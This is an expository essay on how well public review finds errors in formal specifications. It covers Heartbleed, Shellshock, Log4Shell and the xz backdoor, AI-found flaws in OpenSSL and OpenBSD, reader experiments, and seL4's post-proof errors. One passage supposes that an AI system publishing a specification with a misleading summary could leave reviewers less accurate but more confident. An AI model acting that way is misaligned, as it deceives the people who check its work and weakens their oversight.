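These statistics come from software that people run, whereas a specification rarely runs. If a specification is too weak, the verified program may still behave well for years, giving users no reason to complain. People would then have to find the error by reading, which accounted for few of the flaws found in curl. For the same number of lines and readers, an error in a specification could well last longer than one in ordinary code.

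In other ways specifications are easier to review. One person can read *IronFleet*'s top-level specifications in full, which nobody can do with the Linux kernel. Public readers also do not normally edit what they read, so they do not introduce flaws the way the many editors of a Linux file can. The Linux result is therefore not evidence against inviting more readers.

Data on vulnerabilities are more relevant to specifications than data on ordinary bugs. A program with a vulnerability usually works in normal use, but its developers failed to rule something out, as happens when a specification is too weak. Camilo, Meneely and Nagappan (2015), in *Do Bugs Foreshadow Vulnerabilities*, compared 374,686 bugs with 703 vulnerabilities in Chromium and found only a weak association. The files with the highest density of bugs did not have the highest density of vulnerabilities. Evidence that users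 find ordinary bugs quickly may therefore not apply to vulnerabilities in the same program, let alone to specifications.

Meneely notes that the Linux, PHP and Wireshark vulnerability records consist mainly of coding mistakes, whereas security experts attribute about half of all vulnerabilities to design. A specification error resembles a design flaw, such as a wrong assumption about who can send a message, more than a missing check in C code, so these records leave out much of what matters here. The studies also count only human editors, reviewers and bug hunters, so they don't measure how much AI reviewers would add.

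The findings about people probably apply to specifications better than the numbers of days or flaws do. Chromium's files did better when their reviewers had helped to fix vulnerabilities before, and bounty programmes depended on newcomers because each researcher eventually stopped finding flaws. These results favour recruiting reviewers who have found specification errors before, and adding new reviewers from time to time, over relying on how many years a specification has been online.

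## Major vulnerabilities in widely used open-source software

Vulnerability counts seldom separate implementation bugs, which a proof would rule out, from dangerous designs, which a proof might not rule out, so it helps to look at individual cases. Heartbleed, Shellshock, Log4Shell and the xz backdoor are among the best known, and each affected a widely used program whose source code anyone could read.

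### Heartbleed

In March 2012 OpenSSL, a library that many websites use to encrypt connections, gained a feature called Heartbeat, which lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a short message and states its length, and the second sends the message back. OpenSSL never compared the stated length with the real one. If the stated length was too large, the reply also contained up to 64 kilobytes of adjacent memory, which could include private data and encryption keys. *The Matter of Heartbleed*, by Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, estimates that 24% to 55% of popular encrypted websites were vulnerable.

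Neel Mehta, a security engineer at Google, found the flaw on 21 March 2014, two years after its release. He later told an interviewer that he had been going through the code line by line. The security firm Codenomicon found it independently twelve days later. Two discoveries so close together, after two years with none, suggest that people search the same parts of the code at the same time, rather than searching at random as they do in Anderson's ideal model.

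Knowledgeable people missed the Heartbleed flaw before Mehta found it. Robin Seggelmann, who wrote the code, was also the first author of the Heartbeat standard, and a member of the OpenSSL team reviewed the code before accepting it. Durumeric and colleagues think a code review would probably have uncovered the flaw. Mehta did find it by reviewing the code, which supports their view, but the OpenSSL team's earlier review had missed it.

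### Shellshock

Bash is a program that runs commands on Linux and similar systems. One copy of bash can pass a function, a short named piece of code, to another through an environment variable. Environment variables are named pieces of text that a program passes to the programs it starts. When bash started, it treated any variable that looked like a function as code and also ran any commands that came after the function. Web servers often put text from visitors into environment variables, so a visitor could sometimes make a server run commands.

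Chazelas's *Shellshock timeline* (2014) dates the flaw to August 1989, before the first website existed. A reader who approved the feature then might have been right to do so, because it was reasonable to assume that only trusted users could set the environment variables involved. That assumption became false in the 1990s, when web servers began to fill these variables with visitors' data, although nobody had changed the relevant code in bash.

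Stéphane Chazelas discovered Shellshock in September 2014 without reading bash's code. As Chazelas (2014) explains in *How DID you find Shellshock?*, he had found a different flaw involving environment variables that July. He then thought about how bash probably imported functions, and realised the simplest method would be "a big security hole".

Wheeler (2014), in *Shellshock*, notes that bash's manual mentioned the feature but did not explain how it worked. He quotes the security researcher Michal Zalewski, who said that before the discovery most people would not have thought bash worth auditing. The first repair stopped bash from running the extra commands but still let it interpret any variable that looked like a function. Now that people were examining bash, a researcher found another error in the interpreter the same day, and others soon found four more.

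### Log4Shell

Log4j is a Java library that programs use to keep logs of events, such as failed logins. It could replace certain expressions in a log message with values looked up elsewhere. In July 2013 a volunteer proposed adding lookups through JNDI, a Java interface to directories that may be on other machines. The volunteer supplied the code, and the Log4j team reviewed and accepted it within about a day, according to the *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel. But log messages often contain text from strangers, such as what someone typed into a login form. A stranger could therefore use a lookup to make the server fetch and run a program from another machine.

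An engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported the Log4j flaw on 24 November 2021, more than eight years after it was introduced. By then almost 7,000 open-source projects depended on Log4j, and people had recently downloaded it 28.6 million times in three months. The downloads show how widely Log4j was used, but very few of its users can have read the code.

Specialists knew that JNDI was dangerous. Speakers at the Black Hat security conference in 2016 showed how attackers could use JNDI lookups to run their own code, and researchers presented related work in 2015, 2017 and 2019. Apparently, anyone who knew this either didn't examine Log4j closely enough to make the connection or kept quiet about it. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that a focused review by someone with the right experience could have found the flaw in 2013, but that the volunteers who ran the project lacked the resources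 for one. Log4j's developers told the Board that automated security testing would not have caught the flaw.

### The xz backdoor

In early 2024, somebody hid malicious code in two releases of xz, a set of tools for compressing files. *Security Alert* (2024) dates the releases to late February and 9 March. The code came through the account of someone with permission to change the project. It interfered with the program that many Linux machines use for remote logins, probably to let the attacker in.

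Andres Freund, a database developer, exposed the xz backdoor on 29 March 2024. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) reports that he had noticed remote logins using too much processor time and errors from a memory-checking tool. A failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He adds that he is not a security researcher.

Reading the project's public repository would probably not have exposed the backdoor. One part of it was only in the release archives, which Linux distributions download and build. The rest was in the repository, disguised as compressed files for testing. Comparing the archives with the repository could have revealed the difference, but that is a separate task from reading the code.

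The case fits Raymond's original argument for Linus's law quite well. One user out of many noticed something odd and could trace the cause because the files were public. The discovery was also lucky, since the attacker might have written faster code that nobody noticed.

### Which flaws a proof would have stopped

| Flaw | Time in public view | How someone found it | Where the fault lay | Would a proof of the intended design have stopped it? |
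|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed | 2 years | Line-by-line reading, and separately by a security firm | Code that broke the published standard | Yes |
| Shellshock | 25 years | Reasoning about how a known feature probably worked | Partly code, partly a design that trusted environment variables | In part |
| Log4Shell | 8 years | Report from a company's security engineer | Design that allowed lookups in untrusted text | No |
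| xz backdoor | 5 weeks | Slow logins and memory errors | Sabotage of the released files | Only if the proof covered the released program |

As with curl, nearly all of the delay in fixing these vulnerabilities came before anyone reported them. OpenSSL released a repair six days after Google's report, bash had a lasting repair after 15 days, and Log4j released its first repair after 16.

Heartbleed was an implementation bug. Seggelmann, Tuexen and Williams (2012), in *Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security (DTLS) Heartbeat Extension*, require the receiver to discard a message silently if its stated length is too large. A message consists of one byte for its type, two for the stated length, the content itself and at least 16 bytes of padding. A formal specification would therefore let the receiver reply only if

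1 + 2 + stated length + 16 ≤ actual length of the message

The fix adds this check. In BoringSSL, Google's version of OpenSSL, a comment beside it cites the relevant section of the standard. If the specification had included the rule from the standard, the code could not have been proved correct without the check. Requiring a proof that the program never reads beyond the message it received would also have exposed the error.

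A second library, GnuTLS, also lacked the exact check. According to a mailing-list post, *Incorrect SSL heartbeat bounds checking (not exploitable)*, its looser check meant the library could return some padding but nothing from outside the message. Two teams had failed to follow the same rule, much as Knight and Leveson's programmers forgot the same cases.

Verifying Log4j against a specification based on the 2013 proposal would not have prevented Log4Shell. That specification would have required Log4j to replace a lookup expression with whatever the directory returned. The code did that, so the proof would have succeeded. This would have been a specification error in the usual sense, because the specification would have allowed strangers to run programs on users' servers, which nobody wanted.

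Shellshock is harder to classify. *Shellshock* (Wheeler, 2025), a mailing-list message with the same title as Wheeler's essay, quotes Jacob Bachmeyer, who insists that the flaw was clearly a vulnerability in bash because bash ran text that came after the function. A specification that said "import the function and do nothing else" would have ruled that out, and a proof would also have ruled out the later errors in the interpreter. But if the specification had described the existing method of interpreting the whole variable as code, the proof would have succeeded despite the flaw. Either specification might also have included the outdated assumption that strangers cannot set environment variables.

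A general security rule, such as "text from outsiders never runs as code", would have ruled out both Shellshock and Log4Shell. But someone has to think of the rule and then define "outsiders", which is difficult for bash because its purpose is to run text as code.

Writing a specification might still have helped. Wheeler thinks people would have spotted Shellshock much sooner if the manual had documented that bash treats any variable starting with certain characters as a function. A formal specification would have had to include something like that. Chazelas's discovery supports Wheeler's view, since Chazelas worked from a guess about what bash did, which is the kind of information a specification provides. Log4j is less encouraging, because the request for JNDI lookups was public and described what the feature would do, yet the people who reviewed it saw no problem.

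The xz backdoor would have evaded a proof about the source code in the repository, because users were running a program built from something different. To catch it, a proof would have to cover the program users install, with a specification that forbids a compression library from altering other software. Without such a proof, the process that turns source code into a release is part of the trusted computing base, and public reviewers need to inspect it too.

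### Money and reviewers after Heartbleed

OpenSSL's code had been public since 1998, but few people were responsible for maintaining it. Steve Marquess, who managed the project's finances, wrote after Heartbleed that it usually received about $2,000 a year in donations and had one full-time developer. Durumeric and colleagues describe OpenSSL's support as negligible, given how many websites depended on it.

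Funding improved quickly after the disclosure. In April 2014 the Linux Foundation and several large technology companies set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative to support important open-source projects. By the end of May it had agreed to pay for two full-time OpenSSL developers and an outside audit. The companies had used OpenSSL for years and could have paid for such work at any time. Each may have left it to the others, as Anderson warned defenders might.

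The change did not reach every project that needed it. In 2022 the Cyber Safety Review Board found that the volunteer-based open-source community still lacked the resources for expert audits, and it recommended that government and companies fund them.

The number of people with time set aside to read a published specification is therefore a better guide to whether its errors will be caught than the number who could read it. Even paid reviewers can miss flaws, as later discoveries in OpenSSL showed.

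### Old flaws that AI systems found

In 2025 and 2026, AI systems found old flaws in some of the most heavily examined open-source projects. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, describe using a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They gave the model a project's source code, asked it to find a vulnerability and let it run the program to check possible flaws. They told each of many copies to focus on a different file, so that the copies would not all find the same flaws. Another copy then checked whether each reported flaw was real and important.

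The model found a flaw from 1998 in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Code for handling network traffic checked one end of a range of numbers but not the other. This was harmless by itself, but together with two other weaknesses it let an attacker crash the machine remotely. The search took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

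The model also found a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg, a library that many services use to process video. It came from a mistake made in 2003 that became dangerous when developers reorganised the code in 2010. Carlini and colleagues point out that every human reviewer and fuzzer had missed it. They do not consider it critical, because an attacker would probably struggle to do more than crash the program.

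In September 2025 the security firm AISLE reported three flaws in OpenSSL that its AI system had found, one of them 15 years old. On 27 January 2026 the OpenSSL project published twelve more, and AISLE says its system found all of them. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* credits AISLE's staff with all twelve, in one case jointly with an outsider. It rates one flaw high severity, one moderate and ten low.

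AISLE dates three of the twelve vulnerabilities to between 1998 and 2000. One came from SSLeay, OpenSSL's predecessor, according to a statement quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (2026). All three went undetected despite years of automated testing and the extra staff and audits that followed Heartbleed. They were less serious than Heartbleed, however. Only three of the twelve affect the oldest version on OpenSSL's list, and all three are rated low severity. The high-severity flaw affects only version 3.0 and later, so it was a few years old.

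These discoveries are good evidence that flaws can survive decades of publication, even in projects with a strong reputation for security. They are weaker evidence that people cannot see such flaws, because nobody knows how many people had carefully read the faulty lines in OpenBSD, and it may be very few. Nobody gave human experts the same budget and instructions for comparison, either. Carlini and colleagues say that almost all the trivial bugs in such projects had already been found and patched, which suggests that earlier review and testing worked well on the easier bugs.

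It is also uncertain how well these methods would work on specifications. Carlini and colleagues focused on memory errors partly because a standard tool can confirm them automatically. They sent the developers of the Firefox browser 112 reports from an earlier model, and all were genuine. No tool can automatically confirm that a specification differs from what its authors wanted.

One of the OpenSSL flaws is more encouraging because it suggests that AI auditors can find more than memory errors. For some types of signature, a command-line tool processed only the first 16 megabytes of a file and reported success. Nothing crashed, so finding the flaw required noticing that the tool's behaviour was wrong. However, the tool's documentation already described the correct behaviour, whereas nobody had written down the rule that would have excluded Log4Shell.

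### The bias of judging review by famous failures

Schneier on Security's *Nasty Vulnerability found in Bash* (2014) predicted that people would combine Shellshock with Heartbleed and claim a trend in open-source software, and it asked for data beyond those two cases. The same caution applies to all four cases here, which people chose to write about because review had failed.

The same four famous failures would have occurred whether readers had caught all but four of 4,000 serious flaws or only four of eight. The cases don't show which is closer to the truth, because flaws that reviewers catch early rarely become famous. For example, the developers of ksh, another command program, decided not to let it import functions, so it never had Shellshock. Whatever their reason was, few people know about that decision.

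The vulnerabilities found by AI are also a selected sample. When Carlini and colleagues published their report, more than 99% of the vulnerabilities the model had found were still unpatched, so they could describe only a few. They also picked examples they considered particularly interesting.

Undiscovered flaws may well differ from the known ones. A memory error can crash a program or trigger a warning from a testing tool, but a dangerous feature that works as designed does neither. Errors like Log4Shell may therefore be more common among undiscovered flaws than among the famous ones, in which case the known record would understate how common specification errors are.

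The four cases can therefore show how review fails, but not how often. To measure how often it fails, researchers need to know in advance how many errors a document contains, for instance because they planted them, and then count how many its readers find.

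## Experiments on people reading formal specifications

Few experiments have measured how often readers notice errors in formal specifications by giving them specifications with known faults. Most of these experiments used short specifications and readers with little verification experience. In several, readers approved about half or more of the faulty specifications, and they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

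Researchers often claim that people can understand formal specifications, but they test the claim far less often. A literature search in *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that called specifications in temporal logic, a family of notations for behaviour over time, interpretable by humans. No paper had tested the claim on anyone but its own authors.

### Judging the rules of a game

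Siu, Leahy and Mann, who work at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, then ran a test of their own. They used signal temporal logic, which states how measured quantities must behave over time. In this notation, G means "at every moment in this interval" and F means "at some moment in this interval". Siu and colleagues quote the following rule from earlier research as a simple case (the letters A, B and C are added here):

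```
(A and B) or (not A and C)

A = G[470,491] (z < 1.69)
B = G[473,490] (v_y ≥ 3.31)
C = F[473,491] (y < 10.54)
```

In words, if z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491, then v_y must stay at 3.31 or more from 473 to 490. Otherwise, y must drop below 10.54 at least once between 473 and 491. Readers can easily take "not A" to mean that z stays at or above 1.69 throughout, but z only has to be there at one moment. A reader who translates the whole rule correctly still has to work out whether anyone would want a machine to behave that way.

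The experiment tested this last step. Each of 62 adults saw the starting positions in a game of capture the flag and a rule for the blue team's movements. Blue wins by bringing a flag home without running into the red players, who never move. Participants had to say whether every plan that obeys the rule would win and, if not, whether the rule allowed a loss or no plan could obey it at all. They each judged 30 cases, drawn from a pool of 60 in which half of the rules were valid, and earned more for correct answers.

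Participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants were usually right about valid rules and usually wrong about rules that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that many looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it.

Suppose, for example, that a rule requires blue to reach the flag within 30 steps and to keep away from the red players for the first 20. This rule is too weak, because it allows blue to walk into a red player at step 25. A reader who sketches a sensible route will find that it wins, and may accept the rule. To notice the error, the reader has to look for the worst plan that the rule allows.

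Unfamiliar symbols cannot fully explain the participants' errors. Participants saw some rules as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. The length of the rules made no significant difference either, but according to MIT News (2023), none was longer than the equivalent of a paragraph.

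People who rated themselves more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the relationship was weak (rank correlation 0.28). The 13 most familiar participants were very confident, and no less confident when they were wrong. This confidence may be a more serious problem than the novices' low scores, because other readers of a published specification are likely to trust an expert who confidently approves it.

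### Making readers give examples

If readers stop at the first winning plan, making them explore further might help. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested this in *STL*, a follow-up from the same laboratory, with 55 adults and a simpler game. In the game, blue has 30 steps to reach a goal without coming within one space of a red player. Each participant judged whether ten rules were valid. A control group only gave answers. Two other groups had to draw three winning paths before calling a rule valid, or one losing path before calling it invalid. For one of these groups, software checked that each path obeyed the rule.

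Accuracy was 62% in the control group, 66% in the group that drew paths without checks and 67% in the group with checks. The differences were not significant, and drawing paths roughly doubled the time people took. Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. This is not clearly better than the 45% in the earlier experiment, because guessing between the two possible answers would now give 50%. Hurley and colleagues also excluded eight people who had given up.

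Participants in this second experiment did not do significantly worse on invalid rules, so the bias towards acceptance may depend on the task. Two of the three groups had to think about losing paths before they could reject a rule, which may have weakened the bias. But the experiment also had fewer participants and far fewer answers, so it could have missed a moderate bias.

In the group without checks, 34% of the paths broke the rule they were supposed to follow. People who wrongly accepted an invalid rule were more likely to have drawn paths that obeyed it than people who rightly rejected it. Someone can therefore understand a rule well enough to give three good examples and still miss the bad one, while others reject a bad rule for a faulty reason. One participant described the more suitable method of imagining a "suicidal" robot that wants to be caught and asking whether the rule would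 stop it.

### Misunderstandings that many readers share

Some mistakes come from misunderstanding the notation. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested how well people understand linear temporal logic, which treats time as a sequence of states. They began the project after a roboticist explained the logic incorrectly in a research talk and the audience, some of whom knew the logic, did not notice. They asked students on a logic course and researchers who had used the logic to translate short formulas into English, and English sentences into formulas.

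| Group | Wrong when translating into English | Wrong when translating into logic |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |

The first column is moderately encouraging for public review, since reviewers read formulas more than they write them. But participants only had to say what a formula meant, not judge whether it was the right one.

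One task was to write that a red light is on in exactly one state, which need not be the first. A common wrong answer was

```
eventually(Red and after(always(not Red)))
```

Here "after" means "in the next state". The formula requires a state in which the light is on and after which it stays off forever. Now suppose that the light is on, off, on, and then off for good. The third state meets the requirement, so the formula holds, although the light was on twice. The formula is too weak. A correct version also keeps the light off beforehand:

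```
(not Red) until (Red and after(always(not Red)))
```

Fifteen students and two formal-methods researchers made this mistake, apparently because they assumed that "eventually" refers to the first time the light comes on. Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper. They did not ask participants to review the faulty formula, but people who would write it themselves are unlikely to object to it.

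Students had even more trouble with "until". In this logic, "x until y" requires y to happen eventually, but half of the 2021 students and nine of the 11 later students overlooked this when reading. If a specification requires an alarm to stay off until a fault occurs, a machine that never develops a fault violates it. A reviewer with the same misunderstanding would see nothing wrong.

Readers also bring habits from programming. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer (2014), in *Formal Specification Comprehension*, tested 25 students who were most of the way through a course on Z, an older specification language. The students correctly answered 89% of questions about symbols and 79% of questions about "if … then" statements, but only 63% of questions about operations with incomplete descriptions. A program variable keeps its value unless the code changes it, but a Z operation can let a variable take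 any value unless the specification says that it stays the same. A specification of a bank transfer that describes only the two accounts involved could therefore allow every other balance to change. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer think the students read the specifications as if they were programs, and so assumed the missing condition.

Siu and colleagues summarise experiments from the 1990s in which Vinter and colleagues found that even computer scientists trained in Z sometimes fell back on everyday habits of reasoning. Years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer reported more favourable results. Their students answered 83% of questions about a single "if … then" correctly and had real difficulty only when one was nested in another.

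### Programmers judging AI-written conditions

A newer experiment is closer to the work people may do when AI systems write most code. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) showed 86 Python programmers short functions with their documentation and a postcondition written by a language model for each function. A postcondition is a condition on the function's result, like the "ensures" lines in the sorting example. The programmers had to decide whether each postcondition was correct.

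One of the examples in the paper concerns a function that should report whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given limit. With shorter names, the model's condition is

```
not result or any(abs(a - b) < limit
                  for a in nums for b in nums if a != b)
```

This condition has two errors. It is too weak because it requires nothing when the function returns False, so a function that always returned False would pass. It is also too strong because "a != b", which was meant to stop the program from comparing a number with itself, compares values instead of positions. For the list [2, 2], the function should return True, but the condition then fails because it ignores the only pair.

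Participants judged 74% of the correct conditions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and rated their confidence at about four out of five in both cases. Kaufman and Murali counted a condition as incorrect if it rejected a result that the documentation permits, so the 49% figure applies to conditions that are too strong. Failed tests or proofs often expose such errors.

The evidence on conditions that are too weak is less direct. Participants also rated how completely each condition described the function, and Kaufman and Murali found a correlation of only 0.18 between these ratings and the number of bugs the condition could detect. In a second study, ten programmers thought aloud as they worked. They often compared each part of the condition with the documentation, a method that can easily miss what the condition leaves out.

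Plain-English explanations did not improve readers' accuracy overall. Readers were less accurate with poor explanations than with good ones, but more confident than with no explanation (4.25 on average, compared with 3.99). An AI system that publishes a specification with a misleading summary could therefore make reviewers less accurate and more confident.

Two other studies asked people about AI-written specifications but didn't test whether they could find errors. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 participants rated 70 pairs of programs and specifications and agreed closely that one tool's specifications were accurate, but they would also have agreed if they had all missed the same error. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) had seven students complete specifications in Dafny with and without an AI tool. The exercises included tests that passed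 only if the specification was right, but a reviewer of a new specification has no such tests.

### Why more readers may not correct a bias towards acceptance

Kaufman and Murali's figures give a rough estimate of how much a reader's approval raises the chance that a specification is correct. Suppose that half of a collection of specifications are faulty, and that readers accept 74% of the correct ones and 51% of the faulty ones. One approval then raises the chance from 50% to 59%. If ten readers judge independently and all approve, the chance is 98%. But if they all follow the same reasoning and always reach the same verdict, it stays at 59%. Real groups fall somewhere between these two cases, and we can't tell where from their average accuracy.

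A majority vote can do worse than a single reader. If each reader has a 30% chance of rejecting a faulty specification, a majority of 11 independent readers will reject it only about 8% of the time. Public review has an advantage over voting because one good objection is enough. At Kaufman and Murali's rates, at least one of ten independent readers would almost certainly reject a faulty specification, but there is also a 95% chance that at least one would reject a correct specification. Specification writers therefore learn little from a bare objection. They need an example that other people can check, showing either unwanted behaviour that the specification allows or wanted behaviour that it forbids.

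Code review has the same problem with false alarms. In a 2013 experiment, researchers hired 30 developers to search a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. No developer found all seven, so a complete list would have required several people. More experienced developers were not necessarily better. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. So some of their apparent skill may have been a greater willingness to report things, and a project that recruits such people will have more reports to sort through.

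Adding reviewers helps least when they all use the same unsuitable method. In the invented game above, one person who tries to make blue lose is more likely to notice the gap than a hundred who sketch a sensible route. Changing what reviewers look for can have a large effect. In an online code-review experiment with 150 participants, asking reviewers to focus on security made them eight times as likely to find a vulnerability, and a checklist added no significant benefit.

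Better instructions cannot give reviewers knowledge they lack, though, so a project needs different reviewers to find errors that require it. In another experiment, many developers who had missed a vulnerability found it after being warned that it was there, but 60 participants still could not.

### How far the results apply to expert review

Experienced verification engineers would probably do better than the people in these experiments. Most of Siu and colleagues' participants had little or no training, and only seven of Hurley and colleagues' participants rated their familiarity with formal methods above three out of five. The participants worked alone, and Hurley and colleagues' spent an average of 20 to 40 minutes on the whole task, whereas Benjamin Pierce needed about a week to understand the main theorem of seL4. Even the trained participants had probably had little practice at finding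 loopholes in other people's specifications, because specialists more often write their own. Both groups at Lincoln Laboratory suggest that people who look for loopholes professionally, such as lawyers and auditors, might do well.

Reviewers also normally have tools that can run a specification on examples or search for behaviour that it allows. Greenman and colleagues point out that if a system and its specification contain the same mistake, a tool that compares them will find no conflict, so somebody still has to recognise that the behaviour is wrong.

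Real review is harder in other respects. Specifications are usually much longer, and their authors' intentions are less clear than the rules of a game. In the experiments by Siu and colleagues and by Kaufman and Murali, half of the specifications were faulty. But someone reading a respected team's published specification, with a finished proof, has good reason to expect it to be right, which could strengthen the tendency to accept it.

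The accuracy figures are therefore poor predictors of how experts would perform. The kinds of mistake are more likely to generalize to experts, because students and researchers made some of the same ones, in different notations and in plain English.

### What an experiment on groups of experts would need

An experiment that tested public review more directly would give experienced reviewers several days, their usual tools and specifications of realistic size. Some specifications should contain errors found in real projects only after a proof, including missing conditions and false assumptions about the environment. Others should be as close to correct as possible, so that researchers can count false alarms. The reviewers should not know how many specifications are faulty.

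Each reviewer should work alone at first and back every objection with an example. The researchers could then calculate what share of reviewers found each error and combine the individual reports to simulate groups of any size, much as Briand and colleagues did with requirements documents. If ten experts together find far fewer errors than they would if their chances of finding each error were independent, they tend to miss the same ones. Comparing groups of logicians with groups that also include network or hardware engineers would show whether varied expertise helps more than additional reviewers. The researchers could ask half of the reviewers whether the specification is correct and tell the rest to find a way to defeat it.

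Such an experiment would need many experts. If only 2% of experts would notice a particular error, there is a 55% chance that none of 30 reviewers will find it. In that case, the researchers could not distinguish it from an error that no expert would notice. Recruiting several hundred people who can read Isabelle or Lean fluently, for several days each, would be expensive. A cheaper source of evidence is the record of errors found in verified systems after their developers had finished the proofs.

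## Errors found in seL4 and CompCert after their proofs

The seL4 kernel and the CompCert C compiler are two of the best-known verified programs, and anyone can read their specifications. People have found errors in both since their developers finished the main proofs. The errors were in code that the proofs did not cover, in assumptions about processors, and in the formal definitions of programming languages that the proofs relied on. Testing and further proof work exposed most of the errors whose discovery was recorded. No outsider is known to have found one by reading a formal specification.

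### The layers of seL4

A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware, so an error in it can affect every program on the machine. seL4 keeps programs apart and decides what each may access. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, describe how they proved in Isabelle that its C code meets its specification. They worked with three layers:

| Layer | What it describes | Size in 2009 |
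|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | What each system call does | 4,900 lines of Isabelle |
| Executable specification | The data structures and algorithms | 13,000 lines of Isabelle, translated from 5,700 lines of Haskell |
| C code | The kernel itself | 8,700 lines of C |

A first proof of seL4, about 110,000 lines long, shows that the executable specification does only what the abstract one allows. A second, about 55,000 lines long, shows that the C code does only what the executable specification allows. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) reports a further, automatic proof that connects the C code to the binary that the processor runs, so users no longer have to trust the compiler.

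The abstract specification leaves many choices open. In 2009 its description of the scheduler, which decides which thread of a program runs next, amounted to this:

```
switch to any runnable thread
OR switch to the idle thread
```

A kernel that always chose the idle thread would never run a program, yet it would meet the abstract specification, just as the empty list met the order-only specification of sorting. Klein and colleagues deliberately left the choice of thread open, so this is not a specification error. The executable specification chooses threads using a simple scheme based on priorities and turn-taking. Someone who read only the abstract specification would not learn that priorities exist and might overestimate what the top-level theorem guarantees.

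### What the original proof changed

Klein and colleagues counted the changes they made to the specifications and the code during the verification.

| Stage | What changed | Number of changes | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| First proof | Abstract specification | About 300 | About half of these 500 changes relate to bugs; the rest made the proof easier |
| First proof | Executable specification | About 200 | As above |
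| Before the second proof | C code | 16 | Defects found by student projects and a port to another processor |
| Second proof | C code | 144 | Defects found by the proof |
| Second proof | C code | 54 | Easier proof |
| Second proof | Both specifications | 44 | Easier proof |
| Second proof | Both specifications | 34 | Limits of the code that users need to know about |

Roughly 250 of the changes in the first stage fixed bugs in the design or its algorithms. Typical bugs were missing checks on user input and code that assumed too much about what is true while the kernel runs. The team had already tested the design by running part of an existing operating system on the executable Haskell specification in a hardware simulator. Even so, a surprisingly large share of the bugs in that specification were simple typos.

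The attempt to prove one layer against another exposed about two hundred errors that the people who wrote and tested these specifications had overlooked. Nobody asked outside readers to review the specifications first, so the numbers don't show how many of the errors they would have caught.

The 34 limits included a maximum size for the numbers that identify address spaces. Without these limits, the specifications required behavior that the C code could not provide, so the proof could not be completed until somebody added the limits.

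A proof that compares two layers cannot expose a mistake that both contain. According to the 2014 paper, the abstract specification was written "semi-independently" of the prototype, which makes shared mistakes less likely but does not rule them out. Knight and Leveson's programmers worked independently and still made some of the same mistakes.

### What a count of zero measures

According to the seL4 project, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code since the team completed the proof in 2009, despite more than 15 years of testing and use. Over the same period, the developers found small defects in every unverified part, even in verified configurations: the start-up code and the assumptions about the hardware and the compiler.

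The contrast is good evidence that the proof worked. A functional correctness defect is a case in which the code does something its specification forbids, and a sound proof makes that impossible. Finding none is therefore evidence against errors that would make the proof unsound in practice, such as an error in Isabelle or in the formal model of C.

A count of mismatches between the code and its specification can't test the specification itself. Suppose the specification of the call that withdraws a program's access to some memory omitted one kind of access, and the C code omitted it too. A user who noticed would have found a serious security flaw, but the code would still match its specification. The developers would correct both, and the count would stay at zero.

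Klein and colleagues conceded in 2009 that, as a cynic might say, the seL4 proof only shows that the code has the same bugs as the specification. They argued that the abstract specification is a third of the size of the C code when both are in Isabelle, that it uses simpler concepts, and that whole classes of bugs cannot occur in it. That is a good reason to expect fewer errors, but nobody has measured how many remain. seL4's *What the Proof Implies* answers both yes and no to the question of whether the kernel has zero bugs.

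### Theorems and tests that check the specification

Trying to prove properties of a specification can reveal errors in it. In the sorting example, the author could try to prove that every output the specification allows is as long as the input. The proof would fail for the version that requires only order, because that version allows the empty list. The failure would point to the missing condition even if no reader had noticed the gap.

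The seL4 team did this on a much larger scale. They proved that, under the specification, a program can neither change data (integrity) nor learn information (confidentiality) without authorisation. The functional correctness proof extends both properties to the code. If the specification had let a system call overwrite another program's memory without permission, the integrity proof would have failed at that call. Klein and colleagues wrote in 2014 that such theorems reduce the gap between the specification and what people require, because they describe the properties people want more directly. Proving them also took much less effort than the functional correctness proof.

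A fault repaired in November 2025 could cause the seL4 kernel to restore the old value of a virtual machine's timer after a program that manages virtual machines had changed it. seL4 (2025) credits the discovery to Alison Felizzi and, independently, to Ryan Barry during the integrity proofs for 64-bit Arm processors. The previous release, in July 2024, had already included a configuration for functional correctness on those processors. If the functional correctness proof covered the faulty code, its specification or one of its assumptions allowed the kernel to undo an authorised change.

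These theorems cover only the properties that somebody thought to state. For example, a kernel that always idled would satisfy the integrity theorem, since no program would ever run and change anything. According to an older list of caveats from seL4, two verified configurations, one for 64-bit Intel processors and one for Arm processors with virtual machines, had a functional correctness proof but no security theorems.

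The theorems also have assumptions. The confidentiality proof assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information can leak, which Trustworthy Systems says is false. The proof covers storage inside the kernel, but a program might still learn a secret by measuring how long an operation takes. A reader who saw only the word "confidentiality" could easily miss this restriction.

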